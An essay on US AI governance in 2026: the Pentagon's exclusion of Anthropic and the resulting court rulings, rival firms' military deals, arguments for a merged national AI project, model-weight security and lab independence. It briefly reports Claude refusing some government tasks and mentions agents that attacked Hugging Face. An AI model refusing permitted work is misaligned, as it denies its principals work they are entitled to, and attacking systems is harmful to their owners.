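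The government carried out only the first threat and did not invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies like the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

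The department's other actions suggest it didn't fear sabotage. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports the judge cited, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. The military also used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

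### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

The first law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Judge Rita Lin, who heard this case in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

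In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin sided almost entirely with Anthropic. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By August the government had largely dropped this claim and relied instead on a lack of "trust", citing Anthropic's hostility in the press. Lin decided that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law didn't cover a company openly enforcing its contract, and didn't let Hegseth ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

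The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's use of the law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training a model not to perform certain tasks to be manipulation, whatever the developer's motive. Anthropic couldn't alter a model the department was already running, but it had trained the model and could supply new versions. The majority also pointed to government tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

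Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law didn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's copy of an ABC News story, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The rulings are compatible on what the laws mean, because the two laws use different definitions. They are much harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the appeals court saw a response to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Lin is more convincing about the wider ban. Stopping an aircraft maker from using Claude in its payroll office does nothing to protect military computers, and Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he announced the ban. The appeals court is more convincing about the narrower exclusion, since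 a buyer that can't get the terms it wants has an ordinary reason to look elsewhere.

But the appeals court reads the law very broadly. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this reading the department could treat any of them as a supply chain risk. That would give the next company a strong reason to accept whatever terms the department wanted.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

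For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider ban, but the department can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. A contractor doesn't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer gives it written instructions to do so, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Michael said on 20 November that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities".

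### What the government can force a company to do

A government unhappy with a supplier's terms can stop buying, exclude the supplier, compel delivery or take what it wants. These methods require different degrees of consent from the supplier.

| Legal tool | Can it force a change to the model? | Can it force the company to hand over a model? | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | No | No | One customer |
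| Exclusion as a supply chain risk | No | No | Military sales, including sales through contractors |
| Order under the Defense Production Act | Doubtful, and no court has decided | Possibly, if the company already sells that model | Its choice of customer, and perhaps its terms |
| Seizure | The government could change the model itself | Yes, if Congress authorises it and the owner gets fair compensation | The model, and perhaps the company |

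The government's simplest option is to end the contract. Federal contracts usually let the government do this at any time if it pays for work already done, and Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

Exclusion puts more pressure on a company because it also affects indirect sales. Anthropic can fairly easily replace the money from the department's $200 million agreement, but a large contractor that has to keep Claude out of all its military work may decide that running two AI systems is too much trouble and drop Claude everywhere. By Anthropic's own estimate, the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, more than any company before it, so the exclusion clearly hasn't ruined it. A smaller developer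 that depended on military sales might have had to give in.

The Defense Production Act would have been a much more direct threat to Anthropic's two rules. Under the act, a company commits a crime if it wilfully refuses to give priority to the government's order. But the act's regulations allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't sell the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that it had never sold Claude to the military without the two rules. The government could have replied that it was ordering the same Claude Gov model it already had, and that a supplier can't use its terms to defeat the purpose of the act.

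If the government had won that argument, the department could have ignored the two prohibitions and kept using Anthropic's model unchanged. Restrictions trained into a model are harder to remove by order. If a developer had trained a model to refuse to pick human targets, the government would need engineers to retrain it and test the new version. Reluctant engineers could do this slowly or badly, or they could resign. It is also unclear whether the act covers such work, since Congress wrote it in 1950 with steel and machine parts in mind.

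The Supreme Court has limited the president's power to seize private companies outright. In 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The court ruled that he couldn't seize the mills without authority from Congress, and he returned them.

### The department's case

The main argument for the department is that voters elect the government but not Anthropic. Congress, the courts and the president decide what the armed forces may do. If a company can forbid something that the law allows, its executives are making part of the country's defence policy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

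Other military suppliers don't have this kind of control. Lockheed Martin, for example, doesn't choose where the air force flies its F-35s. A general planning an operation needs to know beforehand that the software will work, and a vague term like "mass surveillance" could lead to a dispute with the company's lawyers at a critical moment. Michael made a simpler version of this argument on television when he asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

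The comparison with aircraft supports Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons, though. A manufacturer tells the air force how fast and how heavily loaded a plane can safely fly, and nobody thinks it is taking over foreign policy. Amodei said much the same about Claude. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones might become necessary. He also offered to work with the department on making the models reliable enough, but the department didn't accept.

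It could still have decided to take the risk. Air forces sometimes fly planes beyond the manufacturer's limits in an emergency, and a commander may know things about the war that the engineers don't. Anthropic's reliability argument supports a strong warning better than it supports a ban.

### The developers' case

Anthropic has a different worry about mass surveillance, which is mainly that Claude would do it well. Amodei notes that the US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Agencies have been able to do this for years, but people had to read the records. If an analyst needs a day to turn one person's records into a useful account of their life, a thousand analysts would take about 930 years to cover all 340 million Americans. A million AI agents working at the same speed would finish in less than a year.

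This could happen without any change in the law. The high cost of labour protected people's privacy, so Congress had less need to protect it by law. A clause allowing "any lawful use" would let the government do anything that Congress had not yet thought to forbid.

The government also writes some of the rules. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, so a supplier that relies on it is depending on its own customer not to loosen the rules.

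Gaps in the law are a good reason for Congress to act, but they don't give a company much authority to fill them. A company's terms bind only its own customers, and it can drop those terms when it needs the money. Anthropic had already removed most of its restrictions on military work. Still, declining to take part is more modest than making policy. A photographer who won't work for the police isn't deciding what the police may photograph, and the police can hire someone else. This argument gets weaker as a company's product gets harder to replace.

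### How OpenAI and Google settled

The department had another supplier within hours. On the evening of 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks.

OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes". It said it had the same red lines as Anthropic, but the contract tied them largely to existing rules. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the restriction would weaken if the department relaxed its policy. A few days later, after criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI added a clause that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal message that reached the press, and Anthropic later published his apology.

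OpenAI did get some technical control that Anthropic lacked. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and keep staff with security clearances involved. A company that operates the model itself may notice a prohibited use and block it, so a weaker clause with technical control might restrain the department more than a strict clause that nobody can check. Outsiders can't tell how much the filters block, because the work is classified.

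In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil that December. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that Google had also agreed to classified work for any lawful government purpose. According to the reported terms, the AI isn't intended for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google can't veto the government's lawful operational decisions. The terms on surveillance and weapons are therefore closer to a statement of intent than a prohibition.

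Some employees have continued to resist. In March, workers at OpenAI and Google filed a court brief in a personal capacity supporting their competitor Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher known for his work on why AI systems might seek power, resigned over the company's defence agreements.

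A resignation harms a company more when the person is hard to replace. In 2018 Google needed its engineers' goodwill, and the Maven contract was small. By 2026 military AI was a much larger business, every big competitor was in it, and employees who left could find fewer employers that had refused the work. If AI systems take over more of the research, employees will lose much of the influence they still have.

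### Did private ownership work as a check?

Private ownership let Anthropic refuse and gave it protections that a government office would have lacked: its own lawyers, other customers and a constitutional right to criticise the administration. Its refusal made the "any lawful use" clause a public issue. The lawsuits then brought out the emails and the four-page memo, which the department was unlikely to publish itself.

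The refusal didn't stop the department from getting AI on looser terms, because rival suppliers were ready to provide it. Competition probably also protected Anthropic from harsher treatment. If Claude had been the only model good enough for military work, the department would have had to accept the restrictions or force the company to drop them, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act might have been serious. The administration's response to Mythos is weak evidence for this. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of its unusual ability to find security flaws, and the administration kept talking to Anthropic about it while telling courts that the company couldn't be trusted.

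The courts' main effect was to limit the punishment. Without Lin's injunction, any company that sold anything to the military might have had to stop doing business with Anthropic, including the cloud companies that supply its computing power. That could have destroyed Anthropic. But no court ordered the department to accept Anthropic's terms, and the appeals court was reluctant to interfere at all during a war. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, which it said posed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

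Alex Karp, the chief executive of the military software company Palantir, has warned that AI companies that refuse to work with the military risk being nationalised. He has a commercial interest in their cooperation, since Palantir sells to the military and uses other companies' models in its products. So far the government has punished a refusal by taking its business elsewhere, and Trump has said he wouldn't nationalise the laboratories. Karp's warning would be more plausible if all the leading developers refused together. The department would then have no other supplier, and a president could tell voters that a handful of executives had disarmed the country. A developer that refuses alone therefore does little to restrain military AI, but a joint refusal might provoke a takeover.

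In a government laboratory, there would have been no contract to dispute. The nearest precedent is the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build it, partly on moral grounds. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and Los Alamos carried it out. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing that examined his opposition to the bomb, among other things. Scientists at a government AI laboratory would be no better able to withhold a model. The First Amendment also gives public employees little protection for what they say as part of their jobs.

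The advantage of that arrangement was that an elected president made the decision, and voters could hold him responsible. But the public knew very little about the debate at the time because the advisers' report was secret.

An independent team with no military customers would have nothing to lose from exclusion, and a charter like CERN's could forbid military work. The team would have trouble enforcing that ban if it published its models. Meta's Llama licence prohibited military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had downloaded the weights of a Llama model and built a military intelligence tool on it.

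## Would a government project be faster or more secure?

A government laboratory with its own models wouldn't have to argue with suppliers about military uses. But the models would give the country little advantage if China had better ones or had stolen a copy. Aschenbrenner thinks a national project would help with both problems. Plans like his put the government in charge and merge the competing developers into one. Some of the effects on speed and security come from government control and others from the merger, so a country might get some of the benefits without adopting the whole plan.

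### What a merger would gain

The best argument that a single project would be faster is that it could pool the chips now divided among companies. Each company presumably also repeats experiments that its competitors have already done. Forethought, which is sceptical of centralisation, accepts that combining all Western compute would by itself speed up AGI development.

Suppose three American developers have equal amounts of compute and the government merges them. The new project has three times as much compute as each had before. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, one developer would triple its compute in about eight months without a merger (log 3 ÷ log 5 is 0.68 of a year), so the merger saves that much time, minus any delay it causes. The gain comes only once, because chip factories and power supplies would still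 limit how fast the project's compute could grow afterwards.

This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The developers are equal. If one of them already had half the compute, merging would only double what it had, which is worth about five months.
- All the chips can work together. In practice they are in different data centres and aren't all the same kind. Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, while OpenAI has relied mostly on Nvidia's, and engineers would have to adapt software written for one to run on the other.
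- Only the amount of compute improves. If better methods also made each chip three times as useful every year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year, and the merger would be worth about five months.
- Growth continues at its recent rate. If it slowed to twofold a year, tripling would take 19 months, so a merger would be more valuable after the data-centre boom than during it.

The calculation also leaves out the developers' methods. Each company probably has methods that the others don't know, and a merged project could use all of them. Outsiders can't measure how much this would help.

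A government could also increase research compute without merging companies, by ordering a company to move chips from serving customers to research. If customers used half the company's chips, moving them all would double its research compute and gain another five months or so. But customers' payments help buy the next chips, so the government would have to replace that money.

### What could use up the gain

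Google set a small precedent when it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. That December, it announced Gemini, their first major joint model. The merger didn't ruin Google's research, but the two laboratories already had the same owner. Rival companies would have to agree on whose methods, managers and software to keep.

Forethought expects a centralised project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less inventive. A researcher whose manager rejected an idea would have no other company to take it to, so a mistaken rejection might end work on the idea. The project could fund several teams with different approaches, but its director would still choose the teams.

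Government control would make it harder to keep staff. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, and the United States generally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. A top-secret clearance can take most of a year, which could use up the merger's eight months. Civil-service salaries are also far below the millions of dollars that companies pay leading researchers. A contractor could pay more, but its staff would still need clearances.

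Researchers who refused to join might move abroad and use what they remembered to help a competitor. The project would then progress more slowly and lose secrets. It could start with citizens who already had security clearances, but that would exclude many of the researchers whose skills were a reason to merge the companies.

### If China merges its developers too

A country might care more about how far ahead it is than how fast it moves. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead, China's compute also grows fivefold a year, and each merger combines equal developers.

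| What happens | US gain | Chinese gain | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | None | None | 6 months |
| The US merges three developers | 8 months | None | 14 months |
| Both merge three | 8 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| The US merges three and China merges five | 8 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| Both merge three, but reorganisation costs the US six months and China two | 2 months | 6 months | 2 months |

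The six-month lead and the delays are only examples, but the table shows that the country whose chips were more scattered beforehand gains more from merging. A merger could therefore help China more if its compute is spread among more companies. China might also merge those companies faster, because its government has more power over them. However, American export controls limit China's supply of chips, and if China had too few to compete, the United States could keep most of its gain.

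A longer lead could reduce racing. Forethought points out that a country 14 months ahead can spend several months on safety tests, while a country two months ahead can't. But it doubts that a government would use the time this way. If officials had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it politically harder to slow down, even with a comfortable lead. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories.

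A merger would also end the race among American companies, but Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project might compete with one another, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition can also make companies safer. They look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

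Forethought's best guess is that a centralised Western project would intensify the race with China and wouldn't make the United States much more likely to reach AGI first. That guess depends on a prediction about how Chinese leaders would react, which nobody can test beforehand.

### One target or several

A single project would have fewer security systems and perhaps fewer models to defend. It would have more money for security than any one company, and probably the government's best protection. This should make theft harder. But Forethought adds that a very large project could have more weak points than the companies it replaced, since every extra building and employee gives a spy another way in.

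The project would also be a more valuable target. Rival governments might attack it harder and start sooner, before its defences were ready. Forethought isn't sure whether the better defences would outweigh the stronger attacks.

Suppose each of three companies has a 10% chance per year of losing its model weights to a spy. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses them is about 27%. If the companies' models are about equally good, a thief needs only one. A merged project could therefore be more than twice as likely as any one company to lose its weights and still reduce the overall risk. But the companies often use the same software, so one flaw might expose all of them. In that case the overall risk is below 27%, and the merged project would have to be more secure than this calculation suggests to reduce it. A theft from the merged project would also be more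 serious, because its model would be more capable.

Forethought thinks the merger would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. Criminals and small states might give up if the defences improved. China has far greater resources, and a national American project would give it a stronger motive to use them.

The government could provide much of the protection to several companies, or make it a condition of training large models, without merging the companies or owning them. Lockheed, a private defence contractor, developed the F-117 stealth fighter for the air force in secret, and the government didn't acknowledge the aircraft until 1988, seven years after its first flight.

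### How well companies and agencies have kept secrets

Neither governments nor AI companies have a reassuring security record. The RAND Corporation has defined five levels of security for AI developers, and only the highest two are meant to deal with attacks by capable states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company met even the third level, which should usually stop organised criminals and disloyal employees. Anthropic introduced stricter protection in May 2025 but didn't claim that it would stop the most capable states.

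A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The company told its staff and board but not the public, which found out from the New York Times more than a year later. The hacker apparently didn't reach the systems that held the models. The weights of Meta's first Llama model did leak in March 2023, when someone put them online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

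In 2022, Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he was working with Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. He had pasted the information into a notes program on his work laptop and saved it as PDFs, which better security for model weights wouldn't have prevented.

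US agencies have lost secrets that were at least as sensitive. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. These included security-clearance applications, with details of applicants' debts, relatives and mental health. A rival's spies could use such records to find a researcher to blackmail.

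An even closer comparison is with the CIA unit that built hacking tools, because its products were also software that anyone who stole it could use. An employee took a large collection of the tools in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing it in March 2017. The agency's own investigation found that the unit had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its systems, and that staff had shared administrator passwords. It also concluded that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state without publishing them. The unit put security second without facing commercial competition, though commercial pressure might lead AI companies to do the same.

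These cases can't show which side is safer, because agencies attract more attacks than most companies and nobody can count undetected thefts. As far as the public knows, no spy has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. But the agencies' losses weaken Aschenbrenner's assumption that government-grade security would be enough. It would probably be better than the companies' current security, but it could still fail because of one employee.

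Government control and a merger would affect speed and security differently, and some of these effects could occur without the rest of the plan.

| Effect | Main cause | How to get or avoid it separately |
|---|---|---|
| One-time gain in compute | Merger | Private companies could merge, if antitrust law allowed it |
| Fewer different approaches | Merger | A government could own several laboratories |
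| Slow clearances and lost foreign staff | Government secrecy | An open government laboratory would avoid much of this |
| Help from intelligence agencies | Neither | Private companies can receive it |
| Fewer systems to defend, but a more valuable target | Merger | A private monopoly would have the same advantage and the same problem |
| Stronger reaction from China | Both | Keeping the project civilian or sharing its benefits might soften the reaction |

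### How the Manhattan Project worked

The Manhattan Project was under government control, did nearly all American work on the bomb, and moved very fast. The army took over in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and employed around 125,000 people at its peak.

In its most expensive year, it cost about 0.4% of the country's economic output. The same share today would be around $125 billion, less than a fifth of what the four big technology companies plan to invest in 2026.

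Private companies did much of the work on the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Subsidiaries of Union Carbide and Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. More than 80% of the project's money went to making uranium and plutonium at these two sites, and only about 4% went to Los Alamos.

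General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also kept some of the benefits of competition. Nobody knew the best way to enrich uranium, so he built plants that used three methods, and he produced plutonium as well in case they all failed. When Los Alamos discovered in 1944 that its first plutonium design wouldn't work, it quickly reorganised around another. A single project can therefore explore several ideas if its director is willing to fund some that fail. But Groves had a clear goal, a bomb that exploded, and the people running an AI project would find it much harder to agree on what counted as success.

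The Manhattan Project hid its money in the army's budget, and most members of Congress approved the funding without knowing its purpose. Officials told a handful of congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, asked about a mysterious plant in 1943, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman got a full briefing only in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

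The secrecy worked better against Congress than against Soviet intelligence, which by then had known about the project for years. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. So did Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there who didn't know that Fuchs was also a spy. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

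Fuchs had passed British security checks, and Groves relied on them. An allied AI project like the one Belfield proposes would face the same problem, since every member would depend on the others' vetting.

The project also had trouble stopping. Many scientists had joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 American intelligence had found that the German programme was far behind, but the work continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos for that reason. In July 1945 about 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking Truman to limit the bomb's use, but he probably never saw it. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, blames wartime secrecy for suppressing this dissent. The case supports Forethought's worry that a project meant to win a race might not pause once it no longer needed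 to race.

### How far the comparison fits

Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* notes that the US government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science it was paying for. Leslie Groves, who directed the project, could recruit physicists from universities that had no competing product. Private companies started developing frontier AI before the government did, so a government takeover would mean stopping work that was already going well, moving it and restarting it. This would cause most of the delays in a merger.

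Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear policy, examined the analogy in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026). She thinks it rightly highlights the danger of letting one person make decisions that could affect millions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a dangerous model. But she argues that voters choose the president, and that impeachment, the 25th Amendment or officers who refuse an illegal order might restrain him. AI executives, she says, are unelected and answer mainly to investors.

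Her more important point for security is that "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, is much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. States guard every warhead and never sell one, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. She concludes that AI companies may have to delay releases and strictly limit systems that improve themselves.

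This contrast is a little too strong. A customer who uses Claude or ChatGPT gets the model's answers but not its weights, so a company can sell access worldwide and still keep the weights secure. Customers could still misuse the model or train a copy on its answers. A government project could avoid these risks by not selling access, but it would lose the revenue and the public would lose the benefits. Gibbons herself asks for rules that bind every developer, which would also work under private ownership.

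Government ownership doesn't prevent carelessness, even with nuclear weapons. In August 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without the crew's knowledge, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed they were missing. There might have been many more nuclear accidents without rules, so Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* goes too far when it argues that these accidents show regulation or international cooperation would do little for AI safety.

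The objection in The Business Times that a state can't fence in code as it can uranium is right about model weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. After Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, it still needed four more years to build reactors, produce the plutonium and make a bomb. Someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, which is far fewer than the developer needed to train it. A leak of model weights could therefore do more damage than Fuchs's leak did, and sooner.

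AI chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that the sensitive goods covered by the international agreement on nuclear exports each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A government can use that bottleneck to regulate AI without owning a laboratory.

### What the government runs now

The US government's largest programme of this kind is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and which his administration compares to the Manhattan Project. It aims to use AI to speed up research in fields such as energy, medicine and materials, rather than to build a frontier model. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

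The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission. In March 2026 it offered $293 million for research teams (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). Small awards provide up to $750,000 for nine months, and large ones usually provide $6–15 million over three years. In July the department chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. Selection doesn't guarantee funding, because the department still has to negotiate each award (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026).

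The largest project is a $60 million effort, led by Idaho National Laboratory, to halve the time it takes to develop nuclear reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). In October the Department of Energy added 12 large awards worth $159 million. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists examples such as a simulation of a fusion device and software to run particle accelerators. The announcement calls these projects "Super Intelligence", but it describes AI tools for particular scientific problems.

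The first selections came eight months after Trump's order, a delay as long as the head start that the hypothetical merger would gain. This isn't unusual for research grants, because scientists have to write proposals and reviewers have to judge them. A crash programme could skip some of those steps, as Groves did.

The Genesis Mission's funding is also small by the industry's standards. The total in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) combines commitments from more than 15 agencies, including those for defence and health. It is about a tenth of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, and it covers work as different as cancer research and the design of nuclear weapon parts.

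For 2027, the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office to run the programme and support AI supercomputers at two national laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum* shows that the office received nothing in 2025 or 2026. The DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows that the administration also proposed cutting the department's main science budget by $1.1 billion, which would nearly offset the new funding. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons of the Manhattan Project were to develop talent and fund research steadily, and that China is following them better than the United States is.

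FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported in November that both chambers of Congress had rejected the $1.2 billion request. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Darío Gil, who directs the programme, told FedScoop that its funding limited its impact. Backers of an AI project that needed trillions of dollars, like Aschenbrenner's, would have to persuade the same committees.

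Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, in forms such as compute and access to models. The programme depends on them for its most capable AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the 24 organisations that signed memorandums with the department in December 2025. According to the department's July announcement, research teams will use advanced models "made available through industry partners". At Oak Ridge, for example, researchers connected Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves code, to the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer. In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, one of them said that some work that could have taken months or even years took days.

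The Energy Department may want more models that it can run and change itself. In August it began taking applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). For now, its access to the best models depends on the companies and on the president's relations with them. In February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, ten weeks after the department signed its memorandum with the company.

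## Can an independent team stay independent?

Even with federal funding, the US Energy Department relies on companies for its best AI models. An independent team would have far less money and at least as many needs. Funders would pay its bills, a chipmaker or cloud company would supply its compute, a government would decide what it could legally do, and richer employers could hire away its staff. Any of them could influence the research without a seat on the team's board.

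### What independent money can buy

The 29 neolabs counted by The Economist raised $23 billion over two years, about 3% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026 alone.

The money is also very unevenly divided. If the $23 billion includes SSI's $8 billion and the $2 billion that Singh reports for Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, the other 27 laboratories have an average of about $480 million each. A laboratory that made that amount last three years and spent half of it on compute would spend about $80 million a year on compute, less than 2% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

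This is enough to do a lot of useful research. The laboratory could try new training methods on small models, study the inner workings of models whose weights are public, or design tests for deception. Some very important ideas needed little computing power at first. The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and in 2017 Google's researchers trained the larger of the first two versions on eight chips in three and a half days.

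However, the laboratory couldn't train a frontier model, so it couldn't find out whether its method still worked at that scale. Many methods that improve small models do little for large ones. The laboratory also couldn't examine a company's unreleased models without permission. METR could study the agents that attacked Hugging Face only because OpenAI let it.

### How outsiders gain influence

A funder seldom needs to give orders, because a team that wants another grant will think about what the funder likes. When the founder of Sampura, the safety non-profit, asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research expenses, the funder encouraged him to submit a more ambitious plan, according to NDTV Profit. This advice was generous and may well improve the research, but it shows how a funder can change a project before it starts. A team on a short grant may also have to report that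 its method failed just as it is asking for more money.

A chip supplier can serve another customer first, raise its prices when a contract ends, or ask to see the research in return for a place in the queue.

A government can refuse visas to foreign researchers, threaten a charity's tax exemption or use the kind of legal compulsion the US government threatened against Anthropic. It can sometimes stop publication too. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US officials can order inventors to keep a patent application secret, even if the government paid for none of the work. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order in 1978 for an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within months, after his university protested. A team that never applied for patents could avoid this law, but it could not avoid a wider law that made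 AI research secret from the start.

Rival employers can weaken a team by hiring away its members, even if they aren't trying to influence it. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta said he was exaggerating. Five such bonuses would cost more than the typical neolab in the example above has raised.

### OpenAI's change from charity to company

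OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit that would make its findings public and royalty-free, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. Its independence was formally protected by a board with no shareholders to satisfy. But compute cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. OpenAI capped Microsoft's profits and kept it off the board, but Microsoft was the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's computing power, as Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* explains.

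When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board had the legal power to keep Altman out, but the company might have lost almost all its staff, so the board reinstated him.

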